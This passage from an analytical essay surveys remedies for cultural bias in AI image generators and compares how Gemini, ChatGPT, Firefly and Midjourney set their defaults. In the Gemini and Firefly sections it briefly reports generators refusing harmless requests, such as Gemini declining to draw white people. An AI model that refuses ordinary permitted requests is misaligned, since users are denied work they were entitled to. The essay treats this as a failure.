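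A community can also train an adapter without a company's resources. *Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes nine workshops that the software company Gooey.AI ran with the Goethe-Institut in India for more than 200 people. Artists with little technical knowledge trained LoRA adapters for the generator Flux on pictures they had assembled themselves. One participant worked from her own embroidery. Standard models had produced generic royal courts and symmetrical palaces when asked for Mughal miniatures, but the participants made miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi.

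These pictures are encouraging because they suggest that living artists can use a tradition for new subjects. But the evidence is limited to participants' impressions and selected examples, and nobody outside the workshops rated the pictures. Participants also still depended on a commercial base model whose training data they couldn't inspect.

Another adapter, *CTA-Flux* (2025), adds a branch to Flux that reads Chinese prompts directly, while keeping the model compatible with tools built by other Flux users. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of using the culture-related features they had identified. They amplified those features during generation, and they fine-tuned only the layers that contained them. Both methods improved cultural consistency in their tests, but amplification can't supply knowledge that the model never acquired.

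### Refining the prompt

The simplest remedy is to add a country's name to the prompt. This raised scores in Basu and colleagues' survey, but "Korea" doesn't specify the shape, material or colour of a *hangari*, a Korean earthenware jar. If the word *hangari* is rare in the model's training data, the model can only combine a guess about the object with whatever it most strongly associates with Korea.

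*Culture-TRIP* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with retrieved descriptions. The system looks up the object on Wikipedia and, if that isn't enough, searches the wider web. A language model condenses the results into a new prompt, then scores it from 0 to 10 on each of five criteria: clarity, background, purpose, visual details and comparison with familiar objects. If the total is 40 or less, the model suggests improvements and revises the prompt, for up to five rounds.

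The test used Stable Diffusion 2 and 25 cultural terms from each of eight countries. Sixty-six people who were natives of these countries or had at least three years' experience of their culture ranked four pictures at a time, with 1 again the best:

| Prompt | Cultural representation | Match with description |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.73 | 2.53 |
| With unrefined retrieved text | 2.53 | 2.66 |
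| Refined for clarity, background and purpose | 2.56 | 2.51 |
| Refined on all five criteria | 2.18 | 2.30 |

Most of the benefit appeared only when the refinement included visual details and comparisons, which makes sense because a jar's shape is easier to draw than its history. Unrefined text worsened the match with the description, probably by introducing irrelevant details. The fully refined prompt beat the original 61% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% expected by chance.

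The improvement was greater for terms that were rare in the captions of a LAION dataset. The rarest quarter included 40% of the German terms and 40% of the Pakistani terms, but none of the American ones. Image generators evidently need the same help with German terms such as *Rouladenklammer*, a clip that holds rolled meat together, as they do with Pakistani ones.

Urman and colleagues found that prompt rewriting by commercial systems made pictures more stereotyped. Culture-TRIP also rewrites prompts, but it adds retrieved facts about a particular object the user has named, such as hangari, whereas the commercial systems had to invent details for open requests such as a lawyer in Finland. The retrieved facts leave less room for clichés, though Jeong and colleagues warn that Wikipedia and the web have cultural biases of their own.

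### Searching for reference pictures

Some things are hard to describe in words. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, give the example of an alebrije, a brightly painted fantastical creature from Oaxaca, Mexico. A generator needs text to learn how an alebrije differs from an ordinary dragon, and pictures to get the patterns right. The paper's benchmark covers such cultural items along with recent events, game characters, historical objects and diagrams. The best open generators scored only 21 to 28 out of 100 on it.

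More training can't fully close this gap. Of 31,537 characters, objects and other items drawn from real user requests, 93% appeared in only one prompt. Developers can't anticipate every item, but a system can look one up when a user requests it.

*Mind-Brush* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that searches for text and pictures and reasons about the request before drawing. The system in *ToolArtist* also inspects its finished picture and can change the prompt or the reference pictures and draw again.

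Wang and colleagues found, however, that searching on every request improved the average score but made many individual pictures worse. The open generators they tested treated every reference as authoritative, so they copied irrelevant details from it. The researchers then trained the searcher and the generator together. The generator learned what it could, and the searcher learned to look up only the rest and to discard poor results. This scored higher than searching every time, but an automatic judge did the scoring, so people who know the cultures still need to check the result.

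Choosing reference images can also bring back the problem of aesthetic scorers. *World-To-Image* (2025) instructs a model to judge each reference partly on whether it is clear, well composed and visually appealing. The model could therefore choose a tourist's picture of the wrong textile over a museum's dim photograph of the right one. It must also select at least one picture, even if none shows the right thing.

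### Rewarding variety

Better knowledge of a culture doesn't stop a generator from drawing the same scene every time. Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, address this while the picture is forming. They measure variety with the Vendi Score:

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

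The numbers $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 and come from a table of similarities between all the pictures. Ten identical pictures score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. At regular intervals during generation, the method adjusts the new picture in the direction that would most increase the combined score of the new picture and the earlier ones.

Unlimited variety would eventually produce kitchens that don't look like kitchens, so the full method also pulls each picture toward two real photographs of the object. The researchers tested it on prompts such as "dog in Africa", using GeoDE, a collection of photographs people took in their own regions. Precision measures how many generated pictures look like the real ones, and recall measures how much of the real variety they cover.

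| Method | Precision | Recall | Match with prompt (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 0.413 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| Variety alone | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.180 |
| Variety with real photographs | 0.424 | 0.493 | 0.254 |

Rewarding variety alone greatly increased coverage but made the pictures less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Adding the photographs reversed both losses, but they came from the same collection as the test images, which gave the full method an advantage. These measurements also don't include the judgments of local people.

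*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) lets users choose what varies between pictures. They type a request such as "people's ethnicity" or "artistic style", and a language model writes a different prompt for each picture. Across four open generators, this increased the requested kind of variety 2.3 times on average, while the match with the original prompt fell by less than 2%. CADS, which adds noise to the encoded prompt, increased that variety up to 1.8 times but reduced the match by 6%. Another method, which draws 128 candidates and keeps a varied selection, hardly affected the match, but it increased variety only 1.3 times and needed up to 22 times as much computing.

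T-DIG works with commercial generators too, because it changes only the prompts. But it doesn't check for clichés, so its pictures of weddings in four countries can each be clichéd. Its training also includes a small penalty for pictures that HPSv3 scores below the generator's usual output, which could discourage unconventional styles.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can fix | Who does the work | What it can break |
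|---|---|---|---|
| Global training data | Missing knowledge of many cultures | The developer, before training | Scores on Western benchmarks |
| Fine-tuning on a community's pictures | Clichés and errors about one culture | Members of the culture, with modest computing | Originality, if the model memorises the pictures |
| Fine-tuning on a large national dataset | Thousands of named people and things | Many annotators, with a large computing cluster | Distinctions between neighbouring cultures |
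| Refined prompts | Named objects that words can describe | A language model, at each request | Match with the prompt, if the added text is irrelevant |
| Search and reference pictures | Rare or new subjects | A search system, at each request | Pictures that were already right |
| Variety-seeking sampling | Repetition | The developer, or a user who says what should vary | Realism and match with the prompt |

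The trials don't show which remedy works best, because they used different generators, prompts and raters. Most of the remedies help only when the prompt names a culture or one of its objects. Liu and colleagues designed SCoFT for such prompts and show only a few sample pictures of more varied people for "a photo of a person". When a prompt asks for a kitchen without naming a culture, methods that seek variety could change the result, but scorers that reflect several cultures' tastes, or a different default, would address the problem more directly.

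### Consent, pay and control

Collecting more pictures from a community can exploit that community. A company could ask Oaxacan carvers for photographs of their alebrijes, train a generator on them, and sell pictures that compete with the carvers' work. Participants in *Back to the Communities* feared that data collection would be exploitative and that communities would lose control over shared cultural material.

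One approach is to ask for consent separately at each step. At a *Beyond Bias* workshop in London, participants could choose whether to make their datasets public and allow their use in training future models. Someone might agree to train an adapter for an exhibition but refuse to let their data be used in a commercial model. SCoFT's dataset shows a gap in this approach. Residents chose the pictures, but many came from web searches, and Liu and colleagues state that they don't own the copyright. A Nigerian contributor who approves a photograph can't consent on the photographer's behalf. Retrieval raises the same issue each time a system uses someone's picture as a reference.

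Paying participants is easier to arrange. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) reports workshops that paid each participant £75, with approval from an ethics board. The fee is fair recognition of people's time, but it doesn't give them a share of what a company later earns from their knowledge. Participants in *Back to the Communities* suggested that companies hire cultural experts into their development and evaluation teams, which would give at least some people a continuing income and more influence.

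Control is the hardest of the three to secure, because a tradition has no single owner. An embroiderer can consent to the use of her own work but not on behalf of everyone who uses the same stitches. And a group that withholds its pictures may remain as badly depicted as the Rohingya are now. Small adapters partly solve this because they are separate files that a community can keep private, license, or stop distributing, although it can't recall copies others have already downloaded. The community has much less control once its pictures are in a base model's training data, because the developer can't simply remove what the model learned from them.

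## How can a generator's default be set, and what do current products do?

A user in Lagos types "a wedding" in English, with no other details. Many couples in Lagos are Muslim. Many Christian couples there have both a traditional ceremony, often in a hand-woven cloth called *aso oke*, and a church wedding with a white dress. The generator could therefore reasonably show a white dress, but not a white couple in a Californian vineyard.

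Developers can settle such details in seven ways:

| Default | What the system needs to know | What the user in Lagos would probably get | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: the same for everyone | Nothing about the user | An American-looking wedding | Most people get somebody else's wedding |
| Mix: outputs deliberately spread over several possibilities | Target shares, and which details the prompt leaves open | Weddings from many places, few of them Nigerian | The system varies details that the prompt has settled |
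| Location | The user's country or city | A Nigerian wedding | The user is travelling, or working for a client abroad |
| Language | The language of the prompt | An American or British wedding | English is also an official language of Nigeria |
| Stored setting | A preference that the user has entered | Whatever the user chose, such as a Yoruba church wedding | Users never open the settings, or forget what they chose |
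| Learned taste | The user's past ratings or choices | Colours and lighting the user likes, around an unpredictable couple | The system never showed the user anything Nigerian to choose |
| Question before drawing | The user's answer | The wedding that the user describes | The question slows people down, and its wording steers them |

A fixed default can produce varied pictures, but the odds are the same for every user and come from whatever the model learned. A mix also gives every user the same odds, but the developer sets them. If a mix followed the world's population, about 2.8% of its weddings would be Nigerian. A user who received four pictures per request would then see a Nigerian wedding about once in nine requests.

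Developers can also include variety within a single picture, as when DALL-E 3 drew a family picnic in which every family member had a different ethnicity. A wedding picture made this way could show guests from five continents but still have a Western setting, such as a vineyard.

Location can be too broad a guide. A system that knows only "Nigeria" might dress the Lagos bride for a wedding in Kano, a mostly Muslim city in the north. Asking the user has a similar problem, because whoever writes the choices may make them too broad. If they were "Western", "Indian" and "African", the user could answer correctly and still get a generic wedding.

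### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of a deliberate mix happened in Google's Gemini app. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024) gives the company's account. Gemini had started generating images of people three weeks earlier, using the Imagen 2 model. Google had tuned it to show a range of people for requests such as football players or someone walking a dog, because its users live all over the world.

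The app then produced images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), and apparently refused to draw white people. Google stopped the app from generating any images of people, and Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the explanation on 23 February. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing and launch procedures.

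Raghavan says the tuning for variety failed to account for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range of people. He also says the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Many users suspected a hidden instruction that added ethnic terms to their prompts. Raghavan mentions only "tuning", which could mean such an instruction, further training or both.

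Whatever the mechanism, the historical pictures show why a developer can't treat a detail as open just because the prompt doesn't mention it. Neither "a German soldier in 1943" nor "a football player" mentions race, but the army and the date almost settle it for the soldier, while a range is sensible for the football player. The system has to judge what each prompt implies before it varies anything. A default based on location needs the same check, because if the user in Lagos asked for Queen Victoria's wedding, a Nigerian couple would be just as wrong as a random one.

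Gemini draws people again, but Raghavan's post promised only improvement and extensive testing, without describing the default that would replace the old one.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures for the defaults of the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025. OpenAI tested this generator and DALL-E 3 with prompts that didn't specify race or sex, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and classified the people in the images.

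| Result for prompts about one person | DALL-E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| Prompts that produced more than one race in 20 attempts | 52% | 85% |

The newer generator had a more varied default, although East Asian people became rarer. The last row can exaggerate this variety, because a generator that drew a white person 90% of the time would still produce at least one person of another race in 88% of sets of 20. The figures also cover only the people in the images, so a Black couple in the Californian vineyard would count as variety even though the setting is still Western.

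OpenAI also tested for Gemini's mistake, using prompts such as "The founding fathers" that imply a race without naming one. DALL-E 3 gave people the expected attributes 92% of the time, and the newer generator did so 97% of the time. For open prompts, OpenAI said it currently aims for a mix and eventually wants something "more localized to any one user's particular location." It said users could change the default through personalization settings or by specifying attributes in the prompt.

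Later documents don't report whether OpenAI has moved towards that goal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web, develop a basic prompt and make several pictures from it. This mode could show the user in Lagos several different weddings, but the card doesn't indicate whether it would. Neither this card nor the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports who appears by default, or whether the user's location or ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations affects a picture. Both cards mostly cover dangerous and prohibited content, so OpenAI may explain these things elsewhere.

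Programmers have a little more control over prompt revision than ordinary users. With GPT Image 1.5, they can choose which language model rewrites the prompt, as Urman and colleagues did for their tests.

### Adobe Firefly

Adobe's generator Firefly uses a mix that depends on the user's location, at least for people. Marketplace's *Solutions to AI image bias raise their own ethical questions* (2023) reports that Firefly randomly assigned skin tones to the people it drew, following the estimated distribution in the user's country. About 14% of the doctors drawn for American users should therefore be Black, matching the population, although only 6% of doctors in the United States are.

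For the user in Lagos, nearly every couple would be Black. Nothing in this description would change the clothes, food or building, so the wedding could remain American. But Firefly's location setting may affect more than skin tone. A reply in the forum thread *Bias in human images prompt* (2024) links to another complaint titled "Union Jack appearing in images". In the slides for *Harm and Bias Evaluation and Solution for Adobe Firefly*, Li (2024) lists "customized debiasing strategies for different regions" among the measures Adobe uses, but doesn't explain what differs between regions.

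Firefly made the same kind of mistake before Gemini did. When asked for a Supreme Court justice of the 1960s, it often drew a woman, although no woman joined the court until the 1980s. An Adobe vice-president told Marketplace that this had pros and cons.

Adobe's staff have given users different explanations of the location rule on the company's forum. In 2023, in the thread *generating incorrect nationalities* (2024), an employee wrote that Firefly used the location in a user's profile and that naming an ethnicity in the prompt would override it. In 2025, a reply to a European user, itsf999 (2025), in *Alle Fotos mit Personen enthalten zumeist farbige Menschen*, said that Firefly used geolocation, or the location of the user's VPN. Someone from Lagos on holiday in Oslo would get images of Nigerians under the first rule and Norwegians under the second.

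Some users got neither their region's population nor what they had asked for:

- The European user, who was white, complained that pictures of groups showed mostly people of colour. When the user tried specifying white skin, Firefly rejected one of the prompts.
- Another user requested Vikings and got one northern European in four pictures. Specifying northern Europeans changed almost nothing.
- A user in Canada, defaultgkxdz8mmrrmz (2026), in *Your Firefly AI image generator is only generating images of Asian people*, reported that about 90% of the people were Asian. Asking for no Asian people made it worse, perhaps because the word "Asian" was then in the prompt.

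Forum complaints show that Adobe's rule and its override sometimes fail, but not how often, since satisfied users have little reason to post. One user in Japan proposed a switch that would turn the location default off and draw random nationalities instead. An Adobe employee in Singapore noted in 2024 that Firefly offered no way to choose a multi-ethnic group.

### Midjourney

Midjourney tells users that it learns their tastes. According to Midjourney's *V7 Alpha*, version 7 was the first to have personalization on by default. Users had to spend about five minutes setting it up before they could use the model, but could then switch it off. The Decoder reports that setup meant choosing one image from each of 200 random pairs, which leaves about a second and a half per choice.

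According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, a profile needs at least 40 ratings, is fairly stable after 200 and still improves with 2,000. Version 8.1, released in April 2026, requires a profile. Crosley (2026) argues in *Midjourney V8 Prompting* that version 8 moves creative control from the prompt to the profile.

The ratings don't depend on the prompt. Midjourney could learn from quick choices between unrelated pictures that the user in Lagos likes saturated colours and evening light. It would be much less likely to learn that the bride should wear *aso oke*, because that would require pairs of wedding pictures in which one shows it. Hayashi and colleagues also found that ratings of one kind of picture predicted a person's taste in another kind rather poorly.

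Midjourney's moodboards suit this case better. The user could upload photographs of family weddings to guide the model's images. Users can also keep several profiles, which would help a designer with clients in both Lagos and Seoul. Midjourney's *Personalization* explains how to use another person's profile by entering a short code. A setting called Raw removes some of the default styling, according to Midjourney's *Version*. These controls mostly affect how a picture looks, and the guides don't explain which culture's wedding the model will depict when the prompt names no country.

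A learned default can also change without a deliberate decision. On niji・journey, Midjourney's sister service for anime, liking pictures while browsing slightly shifts a user's default profile, according to the service's *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025).

### Open models with add-on styles

People who run an open model such as FLUX.1 dev or Stable Diffusion on their own computers can see more of the process. No company has to know where they are, and nothing rewrites their prompts unless they install a program that does. The base model still has a fixed default, often learned from training data that its developer hasn't fully disclosed.

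A user can change that default by loading a LoRA adapter. One trained on photographs of Yoruba weddings would work much like a stored setting, affecting every picture until the user removes it. This depends on somebody having made a good adapter. If the maker used only pictures from expensive society weddings, the new default would still exclude most Yoruba weddings.

### Generators built for a country or language

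A developer can also try to build a local default into the model. Sber's Russian dataset for Kandinsky 3.1 covers 17 categories, such as holidays, utensils and national cuisine. Vasilev and colleagues argue that avoiding culture-specific features may be riskier than including them. For the entry "Christmas", they searched for the Orthodox holiday on 7 January, so a plain request for Christmas could well produce a Russian Orthodox celebration. But they tested the generator on Russian subjects, so their results don't show whether it draws a Russian wedding when the prompt says only "a wedding".

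An image generator developed locally can still get local subjects wrong. Vasilev and colleagues tried five existing generators on things widely known in the post-Soviet countries, and the generators often failed to draw them correctly. Two of the five, YandexART and the earlier Kandinsky 2.2, were Russian. The team chose the examples to show why its own dataset was needed, so we can't estimate a failure rate from them.

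The Chinese evidence also gives little reason to assume that a generator's default matches its developer's country. Three of the five models in *Exposing Blindspots* came from Chinese companies, but on average across the five, pictures from prompts that named no country were closest to the American ones. That average could hide a more Chinese default in one model. Lyu and colleagues found that switching the prompt from English to Chinese barely changed the social values in current systems' pictures.

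Japanese and Indian projects have mostly adapted foreign models. In 2022 the Tokyo company rinna trained Stable Diffusion further on images with Japanese captions. The artists at Gooey.AI's workshops in India started from Flux. Midjourney's Niji models also serve what the company calls "Eastern and anime aesthetics", but that is a choice of style. A Niji picture of a wedding could have the large eyes and clean outlines of anime and still be set in an American church.

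Direct tests of these defaults are hard to find, though one would be simple to run. Researchers could give each generator and its unadapted base model the prompt "a wedding", with no country named, in English and in the local language. People from several countries, who didn't know which model had made each picture, would guess where the wedding took place. If Russians recognised weddings from the adapted Kandinsky as Russian more often than those from the original model, the adaptation would have changed the default as well as the model's knowledge.

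## Should the default be global, local or chosen by the user?

Evidence from other products suggests that most people don't readily change defaults that don't suit them, so the choice of default probably matters.

### How often people change a default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. The studies compared people who had to opt in to something, such as organ donation or a retirement plan, with people who had to opt out. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by 27 percentage points on average. The effect was larger when people took the default as a recommendation. Users may well see a generator's first picture as a recommendation, since it is given as the answer to their request.

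The effects varied so much that this average poorly predicts the effect in any one product. Ten of the 58 datasets showed no clear effect, and in two the default backfired. The research-methods blog Data Colada criticises such averages in a post about a different meta-analysis, which covered "nudges", a family of techniques that includes defaults. Critics of that analysis argued that its average effect might be close to zero after correction for publication bias. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked their own data for the same bias and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing.

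Search engines are a closer comparison. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with Google users. Requiring them to choose a search engine increased Bing's share by only 1.1%, according to Tech Brew (2025), which reports that more than 2,000 people took part for two weeks. A third of those paid to use Bing kept it afterwards. Many people in another group, for whom the researchers made Bing the default, never switched back, which Allcott and colleagues consider a sign of inattention. Asking people to choose thus had less effect than having them try Bing. However, many participants may have preferred Google, while someone in Accra whose image generator keeps producing American kitchens has more reason to change a setting.

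Most ChatGPT users also left a setting alone. Until August 2025, they had to pick a reasoning model from a menu to use one. When OpenAI replaced the menu with automatic selection, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some people had presumably ignored the menu because they were happy with quick answers.

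If a default suits a share $s$ of users, and a share $q$ of the others change it to something that suits them, the share who end up with a suitable one is

$$s+(1-s)\,q$$

If 7% of badly served users change the setting ($q$ = 7%), a default that suits 30% of users leaves 35% well served, and one that suits 60% leaves 63% well served. The setting adds less than five points in either case, while the better default adds 28. If half of the badly served users changed the setting, the figures would be 65% and 80%, and the better default would still add 15 points.

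Emoji use suggests that people may be more likely to change a default that fits them badly. Human emoji are yellow unless the user picks one of five skin tones. In *Black or White but Never Neutral*, Robertson, Magdy and Goldwater (2021) cite their earlier finding that Twitter users with darker skin were more likely to have picked a tone, and that the tone users picked most often closely matched their profile photo. The work of changing the default therefore fell disproportionately on users with darker skin.

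### One default for everyone

With a single default, two people who type the same words have the same chance of each result, wherever they live. A teacher can write instructions that work in any country, and the system never has to guess where a user comes from. Auditors also have much less to check. Urman and colleagues needed 31 times as many prompts to test named contexts as to test the default.

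Any single default has to show particular surroundings, and at present these are usually American. A developer who wanted to match the surroundings of as many people as possible with one country would choose India, which has about 18% of the world's population, compared with about 4% for the United States. Even then, more than four in five people would see surroundings from a country other than their own.

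A neutral default would avoid this objection, but the yellow emoji, an attempt at one, was not neutral when Robertson and colleagues tested it. They showed social media posts with controlled text and emoji to 488 English speakers in London who identified as Black or White, and asked whether each writer was Black or White. Both groups thought people who used yellow emoji were more likely to be White, and the association was stronger among White readers. The study took place in one city and gave readers only two identities to choose from, so readers elsewhere might see yellow emoji differently. But it shows that choosing a colour no human skin has doesn't make a default neutral.

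Photorealistic pictures require far more choices about detail. In a picture of a teacher talking with students, the teacher might stand at the front while students raise their hands, or lean in to listen to one of them. Lyu and colleagues wrote their prompts to leave such things open, but the six systems they tested leaned the same way on all six pairs of values, for example towards enjoyment over restraint. In the three commercial systems, most of these leanings persisted in Hindi and Thai. The researchers counted pictures that showed neither value in a pair as lacking evidence, not as neutral.

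A developer can still make a picture neutral about one detail by leaving that detail out, but can't make the whole picture neutral. For example, a close-up of two hands exchanging rings avoids choosing between a church and a courtyard, but it excludes weddings without rings.

If there is a single default, someone has to decide what it contains. MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises a 2025 article by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov on three ways of giving AI systems values: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and written principles. They argue that none of these makes a system's outputs sufficiently justified or politically legitimate where reasonable people disagree about morals. Their argument has more force for choices such as whether to show "a couple" as two men, or a bride with her hair covered, than for the colour of a kitchen,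 which is hardly a moral question.

### A mix of possibilities

A mix lets people see options they might not have thought to request. One workshop participant in *Back to the Communities* raised the link between doctors and Western medicine, and hoped generators would offer a wider range of images and settings so users could pick what fits their context. The search experiment gives this idea some support, since people viewed Bing more favourably after using it.

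The usefulness of a global mix depends heavily on how the system presents it. If the system shows one wedding per request, chosen in proportion to the world's population, most users will rarely see one like their own. Showing four different weddings side by side is more useful, but only if at least one is likely to suit the user. Choosing four that meet this condition requires some information about the user, which makes the mix partly local.

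A mix can also contradict what the prompt implies, as Gemini's pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers did. Better reading of the context would prevent many such mistakes, but variety would still be a nuisance to a designer who needs ten matching illustrations of the same office, even when every version is plausible.

### Local defaults

A local default spares most people from describing their own surroundings. In Basu and colleagues' survey, naming the country in the prompt made pictures look more like participants' surroundings, and a local default could provide some of that gain automatically. Participants in *Back to the Communities* also suggested that models could find out who is making the image and where, and use that to produce more representative pictures.

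The simplest way to build a local default would be to add the country's name to every prompt without telling the user, but this would also bring in stereotypes associated with the name. Urman and colleagues found that the prompt-rewriting systems added "desert", "thobe", "palm" and "islamic" to prompts for Saudi Arabia in every area of life they tested, so a user in Riyadh who asked for an office might get one with a palm tree. In five of the eight groups in *Back to the Communities*, evaluators complained that clothing was too heavily patterned or out of date. The rewriting systems did better with China, Ukraine and Romania, where they mostly added distinctive words only when relevant. It therefore seems possible to add local detail without constant clichés.

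Even an accurate national default can ignore minorities. One Nigerian evaluator said that none of the breakfasts was "a typical Igbo breakfast", although the prompt had named Nigeria. Suppose that 60% of a country's people belong to one group and 40% to another. If the system always draws the larger group's customs, it matches 60% of users and nobody in the smaller group. If it draws each group in proportion to its size, the share of matches is

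$$0.6^2+0.4^2=0.52$$

The proportional rule gives the smaller group a match 40% of the time but lowers the overall match rate from 60% to 52%. A developer who judges a local default by overall match rate or average satisfaction will therefore tend to choose the rule that leaves the minority out.

Migrants have a different problem, because their location may be a poor guide to the life they want to depict. A system could try to correct for this by inferring a person's origin from their name or past conversations. That would be more intrusive than using location, and it would sort people by ethnicity, which a single default avoids.

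Local defaults also make it easier for governments to influence the pictures people get. Regulators already use defaults to change what people do online. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that interventions on default settings reduced Google's market share by over 10 percentage points in Russia and Turkey, and by less than one point in the European Economic Area. Those interventions aimed to increase competition, but a government could use similar power to require that the prompt "a family" always produce a picture with a mother and a father. A company with separate settings for each country could comply without changing images for users elsewhere, so it would have less reason to resist.

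A single global default wouldn't prevent such an order, but it would make compliance harder. DALL-E 3 refused most political prompts about mainland China, which shows that treatment can already differ by country, though it doesn't show that any government asked for this. Even deciding which countries should have a default is political. Urman and colleagues included Taiwan and Palestine in their tests and wrote "context" instead of "country" to avoid taking a position on sovereignty.

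### Defaults that users choose

Letting users choose avoids most of these difficulties. A migrant can choose their country of birth, their country of residence or neither, and no majority decides for a minority. Guo and colleagues argue that generators increasingly serve as creative tools, and that such tools should extend what a user intends. They object to systems that leave people no way to resist the developer's taste. Choice also partly answers Schuster and Kilov's worry, since the developer no longer has to settle every disagreement for everyone.

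The main objection to letting users choose is the evidence on inattention. Many users will never open the menu, so someone still has to pick the setting they see first. The search experiment suggests that a compulsory question may not solve this either, and people would answer a question about "your culture" before seeing how each answer changes a picture.

Learning preferences from behaviour removes the need for a menu but can narrow what people see. Helliwell (2024), in *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, argues that AI should not align fully with human aesthetic values. This supports what the philosopher Martin Peterson calls moderate value alignment, the view that AI should match some but not all human values. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast (*#14 Alice Helliwell*), Helliwell says that people can misjudge what is good for them, and cites Van Gogh as an artist whose value the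 public recognised late. A system that always supplied what people already liked might never produce work comparable to his.

The argument is stronger against a learned taste profile than against a setting such as "Yoruba weddings". The setting fixes the subject and can leave the style open, while the profile keeps steering the user back towards earlier choices. The profile can also be wrong about what the user likes. Helliwell imagines a system that infers from people's liking for landscapes that they like green, when they actually like trees.

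But a user's dislike of an unfamiliar picture doesn't make it valuable. Most of the art that people rejected in Van Gogh's time has stayed obscure. An American kitchen in Accra doesn't productively challenge anyone's taste either, since it is the most familiar kind of picture a generator makes. Vlaad (2026) argues that artists can exploit generators' biases to make works in which the misalignment is itself an aesthetic feature, but that use is deliberate. Helliwell's view supports occasional surprises and the freedom to seek out strange pictures, but not the present default.

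Guo and colleagues raise a related worry about "value capture", the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for a simple number replacing a richer value, as when a person who wanted to be healthy starts to care only about a step count. They apply the term to general aesthetic scores, but a personal score could replace one user's taste in the same way. If the system shows only pictures with high scores, the user has no chance to reveal that the score is wrong.

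### Accuracy, respect and beauty

People may judge a picture accurate but ugly, or enjoy one they also find disrespectful. The evaluators in *Back to the Communities* rated how well each picture matched reality, whether it was stereotyped or demeaning, and how they felt about it. The three kinds of rating did not correlate strongly with one another, though the correlations are rough because each country had about three evaluators. The Irish group gave fairly positive emotional scores to family scenes but in discussion objected to how often alcoholic drinks appeared. Their response shows how a system trained only on what people enjoy could keep a stereotype they resent.

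Different rules for the three therefore make sense:

| Matter | What settles it | Suitable default |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Evidence about the place and period | The same for every user |
| Respect | The judgment of the people depicted | A common minimum, which each community can help define |
| Beauty | The taste of the person who wants the picture | The user's own choice, with variety until there is one |

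A global rule is easiest to justify for accuracy. Neither a government nor a user's taste profile should change who appears in an image of Queen Victoria's wedding, although anyone can explicitly request an alternative history.

The user's taste alone can't settle whether a picture is respectful, because the picture may demean someone else. A travel agent in Oslo might like grass-thatched huts in every picture of Kampala, but Ugandans have a better claim to decide whether that should be the default. They won't all agree, as the evaluators' disputes showed, so a developer would have to consult people of different ages, regions and ethnic groups.

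The case for user choice in matters of beauty depends partly on what beauty is. In *Aesthetic Hedonism and Its Critics*, van der Berg describes the dominant view among philosophers, that aesthetic value reduces to the value of aesthetic pleasure or experience. On that view, a picture that gives its user more pleasure is aesthetically better, though a hedonist can still recommend unfamiliar pictures that bring pleasure later. Critics of hedonism reject this view, so for them even a perfect prediction of pleasure could miss what makes a picture good. Neither view gives a company a reason to impose one average taste. Guo and colleagues add that there is no correct distribution of styles, whereas demographic fairness usually has a target, such as equal shares of each group.

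The three matters overlap most in faces. If a taste profile records that a user likes pale skin and the generator then draws every doctor with pale skin, a preference about beauty determines who appears as a doctor. A developer could reduce this risk by letting learned taste affect light, colour and composition, but not people's race, age or body when the prompt doesn't specify them.

### A combined policy and two hard cases

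A product could combine the defaults in the following order:

1. Follow the prompt and whatever its context settles, for every user.
2. For details that remain open, use a setting that the user has chosen.
3. Without a setting, show several plausible versions, including some from the user's location and some from elsewhere. State what each version assumes and let the user keep that choice with one click.
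4. Apply learned taste to style only, include some unfamiliar pictures, and let the user switch it off.
5. When the system knows too little about a culture, say so and ask for help.

The third step resembles advice in *Back to the Communities*, which recommends that developers have a model ask for more information or show multiple outputs when it is uncertain. It also suits the workshop participants who accepted a default for ambiguous requests as long as it wasn't always Western. The fifth step comes from participants. For example, a generator might replace *canjeero*, a Somali flatbread, with chapati or Ethiopian injera, and participants preferred a notice that the system couldn't draw it. Of the 34 participants, 29 described themselves as experts, and casual users may have less patience for questions and notices.

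The first hard case is a Rohingya refugee in Bangladesh who types "a wedding" in English. A location default would draw a Bangladeshi wedding, a language default would probably draw an American or British one, and a mix based on world population would almost never draw a Rohingya one. Under the combined policy, the user would see several weddings with their assumptions stated, and could then enter "Rohingya" as a setting. But generators have failed to draw recognisable Rohingya people, so the system would have to tell the user so and offer to work from the user's own photographs or from pictures it can find.

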